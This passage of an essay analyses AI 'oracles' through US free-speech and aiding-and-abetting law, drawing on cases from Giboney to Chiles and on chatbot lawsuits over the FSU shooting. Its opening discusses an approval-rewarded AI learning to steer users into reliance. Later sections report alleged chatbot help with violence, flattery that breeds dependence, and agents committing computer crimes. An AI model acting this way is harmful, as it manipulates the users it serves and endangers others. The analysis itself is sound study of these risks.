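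The oracle in this model gets a reward for approval in each round. Encouraging reliance gives up some reward now for more later, so it's worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy includes encouraging reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, though the exact threshold depends on the example's values. The reward is defined the same way in both cases, so a developer who inspected only the reward would miss the difference. Clearing the oracle's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't undo the influence the oracle has already had.

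The model describes the best possible strategy, which real training may never find. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, which is close to what Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants did. So the model shows that rewarding approval can lead to steering over a long enough relationship, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

The short-sighted view is persuasive for a model whose training scores each answer separately, using raters who won't meet the model again, but less so for the whole process of developing a chatbot. OpenAI tests candidate versions on a small number of users and looks at how they use the product as well as which answers they like. If a company releases the version that people return to most, it selects for an effect that builds up over many conversations, even if every round of training scores answers one at a time.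 Consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the effects of released answers, would exclude users' clicks, but the company could still choose between finished versions by their popularity.

A developer can find out how far ahead its process selects answers for their effects by looking for the latest event that could still affect a rating, a training update or the choice of which version to release. That event may be a paid rater's first impression if the rater scores a single answer, or something that happened to users weeks after they took the advice if the company compares how often users come back.

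## How American law separates speech from conduct

For about a century, US courts have had to decide when words count as part of an act, because the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" but gives no general protection to conduct. A city needs hardly any justification to ban bonfires but an exceptionally good one to ban a pamphlet. Defenders of a restriction therefore have a reason to call the restricted activity conduct, while opponents have a reason to call it speech. The label matters less in many other countries, where judges ask more directly whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents.

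In the United States, the label largely determines how closely a court examines a law:

- If the law restricts ordinary conduct, the government usually only has to show that it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Lawyers call this rational-basis review.
- If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, such as noise, the government has to show an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. This is intermediate scrutiny.
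- If the law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is strict scrutiny, and few laws survive it.

A few kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation and threats, have long been exceptions that governments can punish more easily.

### Words that are part of a crime

In the 1940s, a union in Kansas City, Missouri, wanted ice distributors to stop selling to peddlers who weren't members. Every distributor agreed except Empire Storage & Ice, so union members picketed its premises. The picketing cut the company's business by 85%, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co*. But giving in could have cost the company triple damages, because Missouri prohibited agreements in restraint of trade. A state court ordered the union to stop picketing, and the U.S. Supreme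 Court unanimously upheld the order in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co* (1949). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even if the conduct was "in part initiated, evidenced, or carried out" through language.

The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct comes from *Giboney*, but it is hard to say what the conduct was in that case, since the picketers did little except communicate. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Speech as Conduct*, a 2004 draft, finds that none of the obvious readings makes much sense. If "conduct" means speech that itself breaks a law, a legislature could remove the protection from any speech by banning it. If it means speech that may lead other people to break the law, the reading conflicts with later cases that protect much of that speech. Courts and officials had already cited *Giboney* to justify restrictions on doctors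 who recommended marijuana, calls for political boycotts and an offensive restaurant name.

Volokh concluded in 2004 that courts should stop using *Giboney* as a guide. Volokh (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Neither Party*, offers a narrower reading, arguing that the exception covers only speech that sufficiently risks causing or threatening some separate crime or civil wrong. The pickets fit because they pressed Empire to join an illegal agreement. An employer's sign reading "White Applicants Only" fits because it threatens illegal discrimination against anyone else who applies. An offer to sell illegal drugs fits because the sale would be a crime even if nobody spoke. A message that is illegal only because it breaks a law against "annoying" messages doesn't fit.

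### Conduct that carries a message

The opposite problem arises when someone does something physical to make a point. In 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. Congress had recently made it a crime to knowingly destroy a draft card. O'Brien argued that burning the card was speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The Court rejected the view that an "apparently limitless variety of conduct" counts as speech whenever the person doing it intends to express an idea.

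They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the burning did contain some speech. When speech and conduct are mixed in this way, a restriction is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than it has to.

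The government wanted people to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly. This had nothing to do with O'Brien's opinion of the war, and the law applied equally to somebody who destroyed a card in private.

The third condition is the most important here because it sorts harms by how they come about. In Volokh's example, the government can use a general law against interfering with the draft to punish someone who blocks the entrance to a draft office. It can't use that law against someone who publishes a book that persuades readers to resist, because the harm comes from what the book communicates. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1971 to Paul Cohen, who had worn a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft in a courthouse corridor. California had convicted him of disturbing the peace, an offense people often commit by fighting, but Cohen had only displayed a message.

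By this standard, almost everything a question-answering system does is speech. A newspaper's forecast can set off a run that closes a bank, but its effect comes entirely from its content, which leads depositors to withdraw their money.

### Urging a crime and helping a group

Words can lead to crime by persuading someone to commit it. In 1964, Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to film a rally, where he said that "revengeance" might be necessary if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued what he saw as their suppression of white people. An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

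In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A speaker may meet this standard by telling an angry crowd to storm the building behind them, but not by telling a quiet audience that the government deserves to fall one day. Volokh points out that the rule would have protected Charles Schenck and Eugene Debs. The Court had upheld their convictions for speaking against the draft in the First World War.

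The imminence requirement reflects Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 argument that if there is time to expose a bad argument through discussion, the remedy is more speech, not enforced silence. His reasoning is strongest for public speeches, which opponents can hear and answer, and weaker for advice given privately to one person, because nobody else knows to answer it.

The test also doesn't easily fit instructions. A recipe for explosives can help a bomber without urging anyone to act, and its reader may take months to use it. Courts have treated this as a separate problem, most famously in *Rice v. Paladin*, a lawsuit over a manual for contract killers. Volokh would protect a chemistry textbook that explains how explosives work, even if its publisher knows that a few readers may be criminals. But he would allow punishment for some other speech that helps people commit crimes.

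*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign organisations that the government has designated as terrorist. Support includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, one of the designated organisations, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations.

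The government argued that the law regulated conduct. The Court disagreed, because the plaintiffs wanted to support the organisation by speaking to it, and whether they could do so legally depended on what they said. It therefore examined the law more strictly than it had in O'Brien's case, but still upheld it as it applied to these plaintiffs, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help could free an organisation's resources for violence, make the organisation look legitimate, or teach it to use negotiations as a delaying tactic. The ruling covered only help given to a designated group or in coordination with it, and the plaintiffs remained free to defend the group's cause independently. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, objecting that the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would contribute to terrorism.

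The plaintiffs lost even though the Court agreed that they were speaking. The result depended on who would receive the advice, since they could have given the same lesson on international law to a room of students. The question of uplift also concerns what an answer enables a particular recipient to do. But the Court accepted a much looser connection to harm than an uplift trial would require, because nobody had to show that the lesson would make any attack more likely to succeed.

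### Promises, orders and agreements

Some utterances change what people owe one another or are allowed to do, simply by being uttered. In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989), the law professor Kent Greenawalt calls these "situation-altering utterances". Examples include promising to help with a crime, offering a competitor a joint price rise, and saying "I will" at a wedding. An order from a person in authority gives the listener a duty, and permission removes one. Greenawalt argues that such utterances are ways of doing things rather than asserting things, and so fall outside the principle of free speech.

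Greenawalt's category is much narrower than Austin's, in which even a warning or an answer is an act. It also excludes most speech that changes people's behaviour. A newspaper that persuades its readers to recycle hasn't altered their situation in his sense. Nor has a doctor who tells a man that he has an infectious disease. The man gains new duties towards other people, but only because he has learned a fact that was already true. Instructions for committing a crime are also excluded, because they only state how something works.

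At the bank, the sentence "Selling 20 million of the 2031 bond would cover Friday's withdrawals" is an assertion and creates no obligation for the treasurer who reads it. If the bank sends a dealer the sentence "The bank will sell you 20 million of the 2031 bond at 98" and the dealer accepts, the bank is obliged to deliver the bonds. An oracle that only advises the treasurer produces sentences like the first. But if the bank requires staff to follow the oracle's recommendations, each recommendation becomes an order, even though its wording and the model behind it have not changed.

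Volokh agrees with Greenawalt that governments should be able to punish criminal agreements, but doubts Greenawalt's explanation. Plenty of ordinary speech also changes what people feel obliged to do, just because somebody said it. A speaker who declares that all soldiers are murderers will look like a hypocrite if he later enlists. A scientist whose work attracts serious criticism has a professional duty to respond, even if the criticism convinces nobody. Few people would call the declaration or the criticism conduct. Greenawalt could answer that a ban on criminal agreements leaves people free to express the same facts and opinions in other ways, whereas a ban on scientific criticism would not. Volokh still thinks that both the content of such speech and its effect on obligations deserve protection. He admits he has no better theory of why agreements and offers are different.

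Volokh objects more broadly to removing protection from speech by renaming it. He borrows an example from the legal scholar William Van Alstyne, who observed that lying on the witness stand is no less speech than lying about the weather. Courts can punish perjury because knowingly false testimony does serious harm and has little value, and calling it an act adds nothing to that reason. Volokh wants judges to admit that they are restricting speech and then to define each exception by the value of the speech, the harm it causes, the difficulty of drawing a line and the risk of deterring other speakers. This is more work than calling the speech "conduct", but it requires judges to give reasons that other people can examine.

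### When the treatment is talk

The Supreme Court largely adopted this objection in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which it decided by eight votes to one on March 31, 2026. In 2019, Colorado had prohibited licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" with minors. The ban covered any practice or treatment that attempted to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It explicitly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist a person undergoing gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

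Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as it applied to talk, but not as it applied to physical methods. Colorado replied that it was regulating a treatment. Conversion therapy has included electric shocks as well as conversation, and the state argued that a harmful treatment is still a treatment when a counsellor delivers it in words. Two lower courts agreed that the ban regulated professional conduct that involved speech only incidentally, and applied rational-basis review.

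Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rejects the argument: "The First Amendment is no word game." All Chiles does with her clients is speak, and her speech doesn't become conduct because somebody can also describe it as a treatment. The lower courts had asked whether the law as a whole was mostly about conduct. According to the majority, a restriction on speech is incidental to the regulation of conduct only if it meets one of two tests:

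- The law restricts the speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell illegal drugs is. This is the line from *Giboney*, and the opinion cites Volokh's brief for it.
- The law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires may also prevent a protester from burning a flag.

Colorado's law met neither test. Chiles's clients wanted help with changes they could legally attempt, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could legally give them the same advice. The law also restricted counsellors according to their message, since it let them help a client accept a gay identity but barred them from trying to change it. The majority called this viewpoint discrimination, which the Court treats as the worst kind of restriction on speech.

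The Court ruled only on talk therapy like Chiles's, and it sent the case back to the lower courts to apply stricter scrutiny. The ban on physical methods remains. *Speech, Not “Conduct”*, by Bambauer and Volokh, overstates the decision when it describes the Court as having struck the law down.

Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, to leave open how courts should review a law that restricts what counsellors say about a subject without favouring one side. Medical care usually involves talking, so rules about it will often refer to what doctors and counsellors say. Kagan thinks such a rule may deserve less than strict scrutiny if it poses no real risk that the government is suppressing an idea.

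Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have upheld the law. She agreed that it restricted Chiles's speech. But she considered a restriction "incidental" if it was a by-product of another legitimate aim, and Colorado's aim was to set a standard of medical care. She relied on a 1992 case in which the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients certain information before an abortion, because the requirement was part of regulating medicine. The majority said such rules were different because they accompany a physical procedure, which would be an assault without the patient's consent. Jackson saw no reason a state's power to prevent substandard care should depend on whether the care is delivered through "speech instead of scalpel".

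Her approach covers speech by a health professional to a patient that is within the professional's expertise and meant to provide care. Chiles couldn't perform conversion therapy on minors, but she could still write articles in favour of it, give speeches about it or tell patients that Colorado was wrong to ban it.

### Is there a workable line for advice?

Jackson calls the majority's approach unworkable and warns that it may make treatment by speech "effectively unregulatable". The federal government, which supported Chiles, conceded at the hearing that the Court had not drawn a "particularly clear line" about when speech is close enough to conduct. The government considered the case easy because Chiles's work involved no conduct.

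One example in the dissent is a dietician who tells a client with anorexia to eat less. Eating less is legal, so the advice isn't part of a separate crime, and a rule against it would regulate only its content. The rule therefore seems to fail both of the majority's tests. Yet hardly anyone thinks a licensing board should have to give this dietician the same speech protection as a pamphleteer.

The majority opinion leaves more room for lawsuits after someone has been hurt. It distinguishes Colorado's ban from malpractice law, which requires a patient to prove an injury, a breach of the professional's duty and a causal link between them. The dietician's client could probably still sue. It is unclear whether a board could act before the client became seriously ill. Kagan's concurrence suggests that it could, under a neutral rule requiring competent advice. Jackson answers that no standard of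 care is neutral, because applying one always means deciding that some advice is wrong. Kagan thinks this erases a settled distinction between regulating a subject and taking a side on it, and finds several neutral rules among Jackson's own examples of laws now at risk.

The criticism is therefore persuasive about preventing harm but overstated about liability for harm that has already happened. Until the Court decides a case about a neutral rule, boards that discipline professionals for bad advice can't be sure which level of scrutiny courts will apply.

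Jackson's alternative also has a weakness. Under it, courts would decide whether the state is really regulating care or suppressing a view, and she acknowledges that every state will claim to be regulating care. She would test that claim against history and the current medical consensus. But Gorsuch points out that in the 1950s the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A law from that time against affirming gay clients would have matched the consensus and passed her test. Jackson replies that legislatures can change the law when medical opinion changes, which is true but would not have helped clients in the 1950s.

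The law could also distinguish personal advice from general advice. In a 1985 case about an investment newsletter, Justice Byron White suggested that a person practises a profession when they take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgement for that client, whereas someone who publishes the same opinions to the public is only speaking. This would separate the bank treasurer's hired adviser from a financial columnist. After *Chiles*, though, the distinction can't by itself separate speech from conduct, because the Court protected Chiles's advice even though it was highly personal.

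### Text that runs

Computer code raises the question directly, because people can read it and machines can execute it. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court ruled in his favour in 1996, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that his source code, the form people write and read, was protected expression. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel's ruling never became binding precedent, although *Bernstein* is famous for establishing that code is speech.

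Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post similar programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

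*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that qualification can matter. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a law against distributing such tools. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order barring Corley from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it, and would have applied in the same way if the program had conveyed nothing to anyone. They contrasted code, which may need only a click to take effect, with a blueprint or a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it, decides to use it and does the work.

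Courts can treat instructions to a person like instructions to a machine. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the same appeals court considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller advertised it as a system that customers should follow without second-guessing. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect these signals because they were supposed to work without engaging the customer's judgement. It made no difference that a person carried out the instructions instead of a circuit.

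Suppose an oracle answers, "Sell 20 million of the 2031 bond at 98 or better". Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a trading program that executes the line would differ from a treasurer who reads it and thinks about it. Under the reasoning in *Vartuli*, a clerk whose job is to type in whatever the oracle produces would count the same as the program. In these decisions, therefore, it matters more whether the executor decides anything than whether it is human.

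### What carries over to oracles

Courts have not settled whether an oracle's output is anyone's speech. Even if every answer were protected speech, this would be weak evidence that the answers were safe. The First Amendment limits what governments may punish, and US courts protect some speech that they know to be harmful. The majority in *Chiles* held that a state needs a much stronger justification before it can forbid a counsellor to provide conversion therapy through speech. It did not find that the therapy was harmless, and the dissent cites reports linking it to depression and suicidal thoughts.

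Speech can be legally protected and still be an action. A state probably couldn't punish a newspaper for honestly publishing a 94% chance of a bank run, but publishing it may have closed the bank. Most of the exceptions to this protection depend on facts that matter little to the depositors, such as whether the speaker intended the result or how soon it followed. Requiring intent makes sense when a court is deciding whether to imprison someone, but a developer trying to prevent an accident has to consider answers that nobody meant to be harmful, including those that take a reader eight weeks in a laboratory to carry out.

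The First Amendment also leaves a private developer free to withhold an answer. A guardrail that blocks a legal answer doesn't violate the user's right to free speech, because the company that runs it isn't the government. A developer who releases every answer the law protects is therefore choosing to do so and can't justify that choice by citing the Constitution.

If courts treat an oracle's answers as speech, a law that forbids it to discuss some subject would restrict speech because of its content and might have to survive strict scrutiny. A law that requires a human decision before software executes a bond order would be much easier to defend because, like the court order in *Corley*, it would target what the text does when it runs. US regulators may therefore have more freedom to control what an oracle's output channel connects to than what its answers contain.

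## Legal liability for giving instructions, from printed manuals to chatbots

The Supreme Court's test for speech that urges a crime fits instructions badly, so US courts usually judge instructions under the law of aiding and abetting, which makes people liable for helping someone else commit a crime. The help can consist entirely of words, so an accountant who tells a thief how to hide stolen money may be as guilty as a getaway driver.

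### A manual for contract killers

In March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in the Horns' home in Maryland. Trevor's father had hired Perry in order to get the boy's $2 million settlement for earlier injuries. Perry followed many of the instructions in his copy of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

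Paladin argued that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions had been. So that the courts could decide this question on its own, the company accepted several damaging facts. Judge Michael Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, called these concessions extraordinary:

- Paladin intended to attract and assist criminals who wanted instructions for committing crimes.
- It intended and knew that criminals would use *Hit Man*, once they received it, to plan and carry out murders for hire.
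- It assisted Perry in these particular murders.

The trial judge dismissed the case anyway. In November 1997, Luttig and two colleagues on the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that decision.

Luttig distinguished advocating crime from assisting it. Courts had already held that speakers at tax protesters' meetings could argue that the income tax was unfair but had no First Amendment defence for helping people file false returns. Another appeals court had allowed the prosecution of a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail to customers he never met. It had also refused to protect people who distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets. The rule that speech is protected unless it incites imminent crime didn't help Paladin, because that rule covers advocacy. Someone who explains how to commit a crime is to blame for giving practical help, even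 if the criminal doesn't use it for months.

The court limited its holding to cases like this one, in which the publisher had "the specific purpose of assisting and encouraging" crime. Luttig accepted that publishers who address a large and varied audience may need more protection, because they might stop publishing useful and innocent information if they could be liable merely for foreseeing or knowing that somebody might misuse it.

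Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so nobody ever proved at trial what the company had intended. The case therefore establishes that printed instructions can lead to liability, but it gives little guidance about a publisher that denies wanting to help criminals, as an AI developer certainly would.

### When helping criminals should be punishable

Speech that helps criminals is a very broad category. Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), includes chemistry textbooks, realistic thrillers, articles about security flaws in software and newspaper reports that name a witness. Even advice on avoiding a tax audit qualifies, although honest taxpayers also want to avoid audits. Volokh would protect most of this speech and allow punishment in three situations:

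1. The speaker gives the information to particular people whom the speaker knows to be criminals.
2. The information has very few lawful uses. Other people's passwords are an example.
3. The information could help someone cause extraordinarily severe harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The first exception keeps little from the public, because the speaker can still tell everyone else. The other two can apply to a publication for the general public. In 1979, for instance, a federal court barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb could be built, although the government's case ended before an appeals court ruled on the order.

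None of the three exceptions requires proof that the speaker wanted a crime to happen. Volokh is wary of relying on purpose because it is hard to prove and people may guess at it. The same message can also serve opposite purposes. In the early 2000s, federal prosecutors won a conviction against a man for disclosing a flaw in a computer system. They later asked an appeals court to reverse it because they hadn't shown that he meant to help attackers rather than to make the company fix the flaw.

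### Intending a crime and knowing about one

Congress dealt with both states of mind in a 1999 law on teaching people about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2). The law has two halves:

- Paragraph (A) covers a person who teaches or distributes this information with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. The teacher need not have any particular recipient in mind.
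- Paragraph (B) covers a person who gives the information to someone while knowing that this recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The teacher need not want the crime to happen.

(A) covers a website operator who publishes bomb-making instructions hoping to start a violent campaign, while (B) covers an instructor who hears a customer's violent plan and teaches the lesson for the fee, without caring whether the plan succeeds.

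The Fourth Circuit upheld paragraph (B) 2-1 in *United States v. Arthur* in December 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* reproduces much of both opinions. Arthur ran a company that sold manuals and training for resisting a "tyrannical government". The FBI sent him an informant, who said federal agents had been to his own house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching the informant how to defend the house, including with explosives, and accepted payment.

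Judge Steven Agee, writing for the majority, compared the lesson to supplying finished explosives. If Arthur had done that after hearing the same plan, hardly anyone would doubt that he had helped with the intended crime. Agee considered the lesson "functionally no different", because without it the informant would have lacked the means to carry out his plan. He therefore considered it speech integral to criminal conduct, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Ordinary aiding and abetting requires sharing the criminal's aim, whereas paragraph (B) requires only knowing about it. Agee thought this difference didn't matter, because a person who knowingly supplies the means is helping either way.

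Comparing a lesson to a finished device works better for judging blame than for predicting effects. A device can be used at once, but someone who receives a lesson still has to do the work and may fail, as most of the novices did in the laboratory trial. A lesson can also do more damage than a device, because the student can use it repeatedly and teach it to others. These differences don't matter under paragraph (B). The student in this case was working for the FBI and was never going to attack anyone, so the government didn't have to show that the lesson had made any crime more likely.

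In his dissent, Judge Roger Gregory agreed that the government could validly apply the law to some people, including Arthur. But he thought it covered so much innocent speech that the court should strike it down. He imagined a professor about to lecture on the physics of combustion when a prospective listener sends a letter describing violent plans, or arrives in a T-shirt that suggests a liking for violence. If the professor goes ahead, a prosecutor might argue that the professor knew what this listener intended. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so the professor couldn't safely ignore the warning. Cautious speakers would then cancel lectures that the rest of the audience had a right to hear.

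Gregory's other main argument was that much of the forbidden information is already public, so punishing one more person for repeating it restricts speech without keeping listeners from getting the information. A 1997 Justice Department report had found that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions from reference books, underground publications and the internet.

The majority replied that the speaker must have the knowledge while teaching, so an author who learns about a dangerous reader after publication isn't liable. It also suggested, without deciding, that paragraph (A) fits information published to everyone better. Applying (A) would protect most authors and many lecturers, because the government would have to prove intent. Agee's further point, that this was one of the first prosecutions under (B) in 26 years, is weaker. It may show only that prosecutors have been restrained,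 or that few people explain their violent plans to a teacher. Chatbot users may explain such plans far more often.

### A reply to one person

A publisher finishes a book before anyone buys it and usually learns nothing about the buyer, whereas an oracle answers after receiving the user's message, which may state what the user plans to do. Suppose a bank treasurer types, "I want to sell some of the bank's bonds and keep the money. Which sales do auditors check least carefully?" A handbook for auditors may contain the same facts as the oracle's answer, but its author wrote it for readers who mostly want to prevent theft, while the oracle's answer goes to one person who has just said they plan to steal.

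A human adviser who read this message and answered it in order to help could be guilty of aiding and abetting, even though the federal explosives law doesn't cover stealing bonds. The exchange also resembles Volokh's first exception, which covers information given to a particular person whom the speaker knows to be a criminal. An oracle's answers will fall under this exception more often than books do, because users tell an oracle things that readers can't tell a book.

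Gregory's worry about the lecture also has less force here. The professor can't easily withhold the lecture from one listener without cancelling it for the others, but an oracle can refuse the treasurer and still give an auditor the same facts. Refusals therefore do little harm to innocent users, provided the system can identify them.

That condition is hard to meet. The treasurer can delete the first sentence, or claim to be training new auditors, and then the oracle has little more information than the publisher of the handbook. A novelist whose narrator is a thief may type something that looks like a confession. A developer that faced large damages for each harmful answer, and nothing for each unnecessary refusal, would probably refuse many people like the novelist. This would bring back the loss of innocent speech that Gregory feared, though through a cautious filter rather than a cancelled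 lecture.

People's intentions may also become clear only gradually. A user might ask about auditors on Monday, foreign bank accounts on Wednesday and extradition on Friday. Each question is ordinary, and a system that handles them separately has no reason to refuse any of them. A human adviser who heard all three would probably become suspicious.

### Whose knowledge counts

Paragraph (B) applies to a person who knows what the recipient intends, and US law doesn't treat a language model as a person. According to Techdirt, a federal appeals court took a similar approach to the hacking law in August 2026, ruling that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". It can be hard to determine which person that is. For an oracle's answer, the candidates include the user, the developer and any company that built a service on the developer's model.

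The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know in the course of their work. At a busy AI company, no employee reads a message before the system answers it. If the knowledge must exist at the time of the teaching, as the majority in *Arthur* held, the developer would rarely be treated as knowing what a particular user intended.

A chatbot's developer knows that some of its many users are planning crimes, but this general awareness is probably not enough to make it liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but their systems had treated its posts much like anyone else's, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. A chatbot's developer can't rely entirely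 on this comparison, because its system writes the answer and may adapt it to the plan the user described.

Deliberate ignorance is a more serious risk for developers. The Supreme Court explained in a 2011 patent case that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Suppose a developer's software flags the treasurer's conversation as probably involving theft, but the developer has told its staff never to open flagged conversations. A prosecutor could argue that the developer chose not to know. A developer that had never built such software might have been careless, but would be harder to call wilfully blind.

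If liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer can benefit from not monitoring conversations. Each conversation a company flags could be used as evidence against it, while a competitor that flags nothing creates no such evidence. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a company can be liable for missing what a reasonable company would have noticed.

"Knowing" can also have a practical meaning for a model that doesn't depend on whether the model is aware of anything. A developer can submit the treasurer's question with and without the sentence about keeping the money, and compare the answers. If adding the sentence makes the model refuse or give advice about concealment, the stated aim affected the answer. If the answers are the same, the model may have missed the aim, or detected it without adjusting its answer. The test doesn't show that anyone is guilty, but a developer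 whose model reliably reacts to such sentences would find it hard to argue in court that its system could not recognise a plan.

### The chatbot cases so far

The first prominent American ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot was one of the AI characters on an app made by Character Technologies. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it on May 21, 2025.

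That title overstates the ruling. Conway wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could argue the point again later. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties later settled, so no appeals court decided in this case whether chatbot output is speech.

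The Florida State University cases are closer to *Paladin*, because they concern information that allegedly helped someone attack other people. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people on the university's Tallahassee campus and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to the murders. In *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Martin (2026) reports that the authorities say ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about weapons and about when and where to attack.

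Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men who died, sued OpenAI in May 2026. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product, not that OpenAI wanted the attack. She says that months of conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either failed to make the connection or was never properly designed to make it. She argues that ChatGPT should have stopped taking part in such conversations and alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police.

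This approach avoids most of the difficulty of proving what a defendant knew. The plaintiffs suing Paladin needed its concessions about intent, but someone suing over a defective product can argue about what the product should have done. Joshi still has to prove what the conversations contained and that a better design would have prevented the shooting.

Joshi's complaint also anticipates a defence under Section 230, a 1996 law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. The law protects a forum that hosts a user's instructions for a crime. Joshi argues that it doesn't protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT communicates directly with users and OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information in ChatGPT's answers. This reading seems fair for an oracle that composes its own sentences, but it is less clear that it applies to one that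 only quotes other people's web pages.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi answered that the company can't hide behind the First Amendment (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Others have also sued over the attack, including Reese Gourley, a survivor (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In a request to dismiss three of the suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments yet.

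Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT advised the gunman. He also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. That suit relies on consumer-protection law, and a federal judge has since sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September, Uthmeier tried to stop the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). A criminal case would be harder for Florida to win than the civil one, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a defendant knew or intended.

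The civil suit has become a model for others, as Calvert (2026) expected in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, flattery that encourages dependence, and agents that commit computer crimes. Courts in nine states will now consider many of the same questions.

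The states' main claim concerns what OpenAI told parents and other customers about ChatGPT. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. A company that sells an oracle as harmless because it "only answers questions" could face the same kind of claim if the answers turn out to be dangerous.

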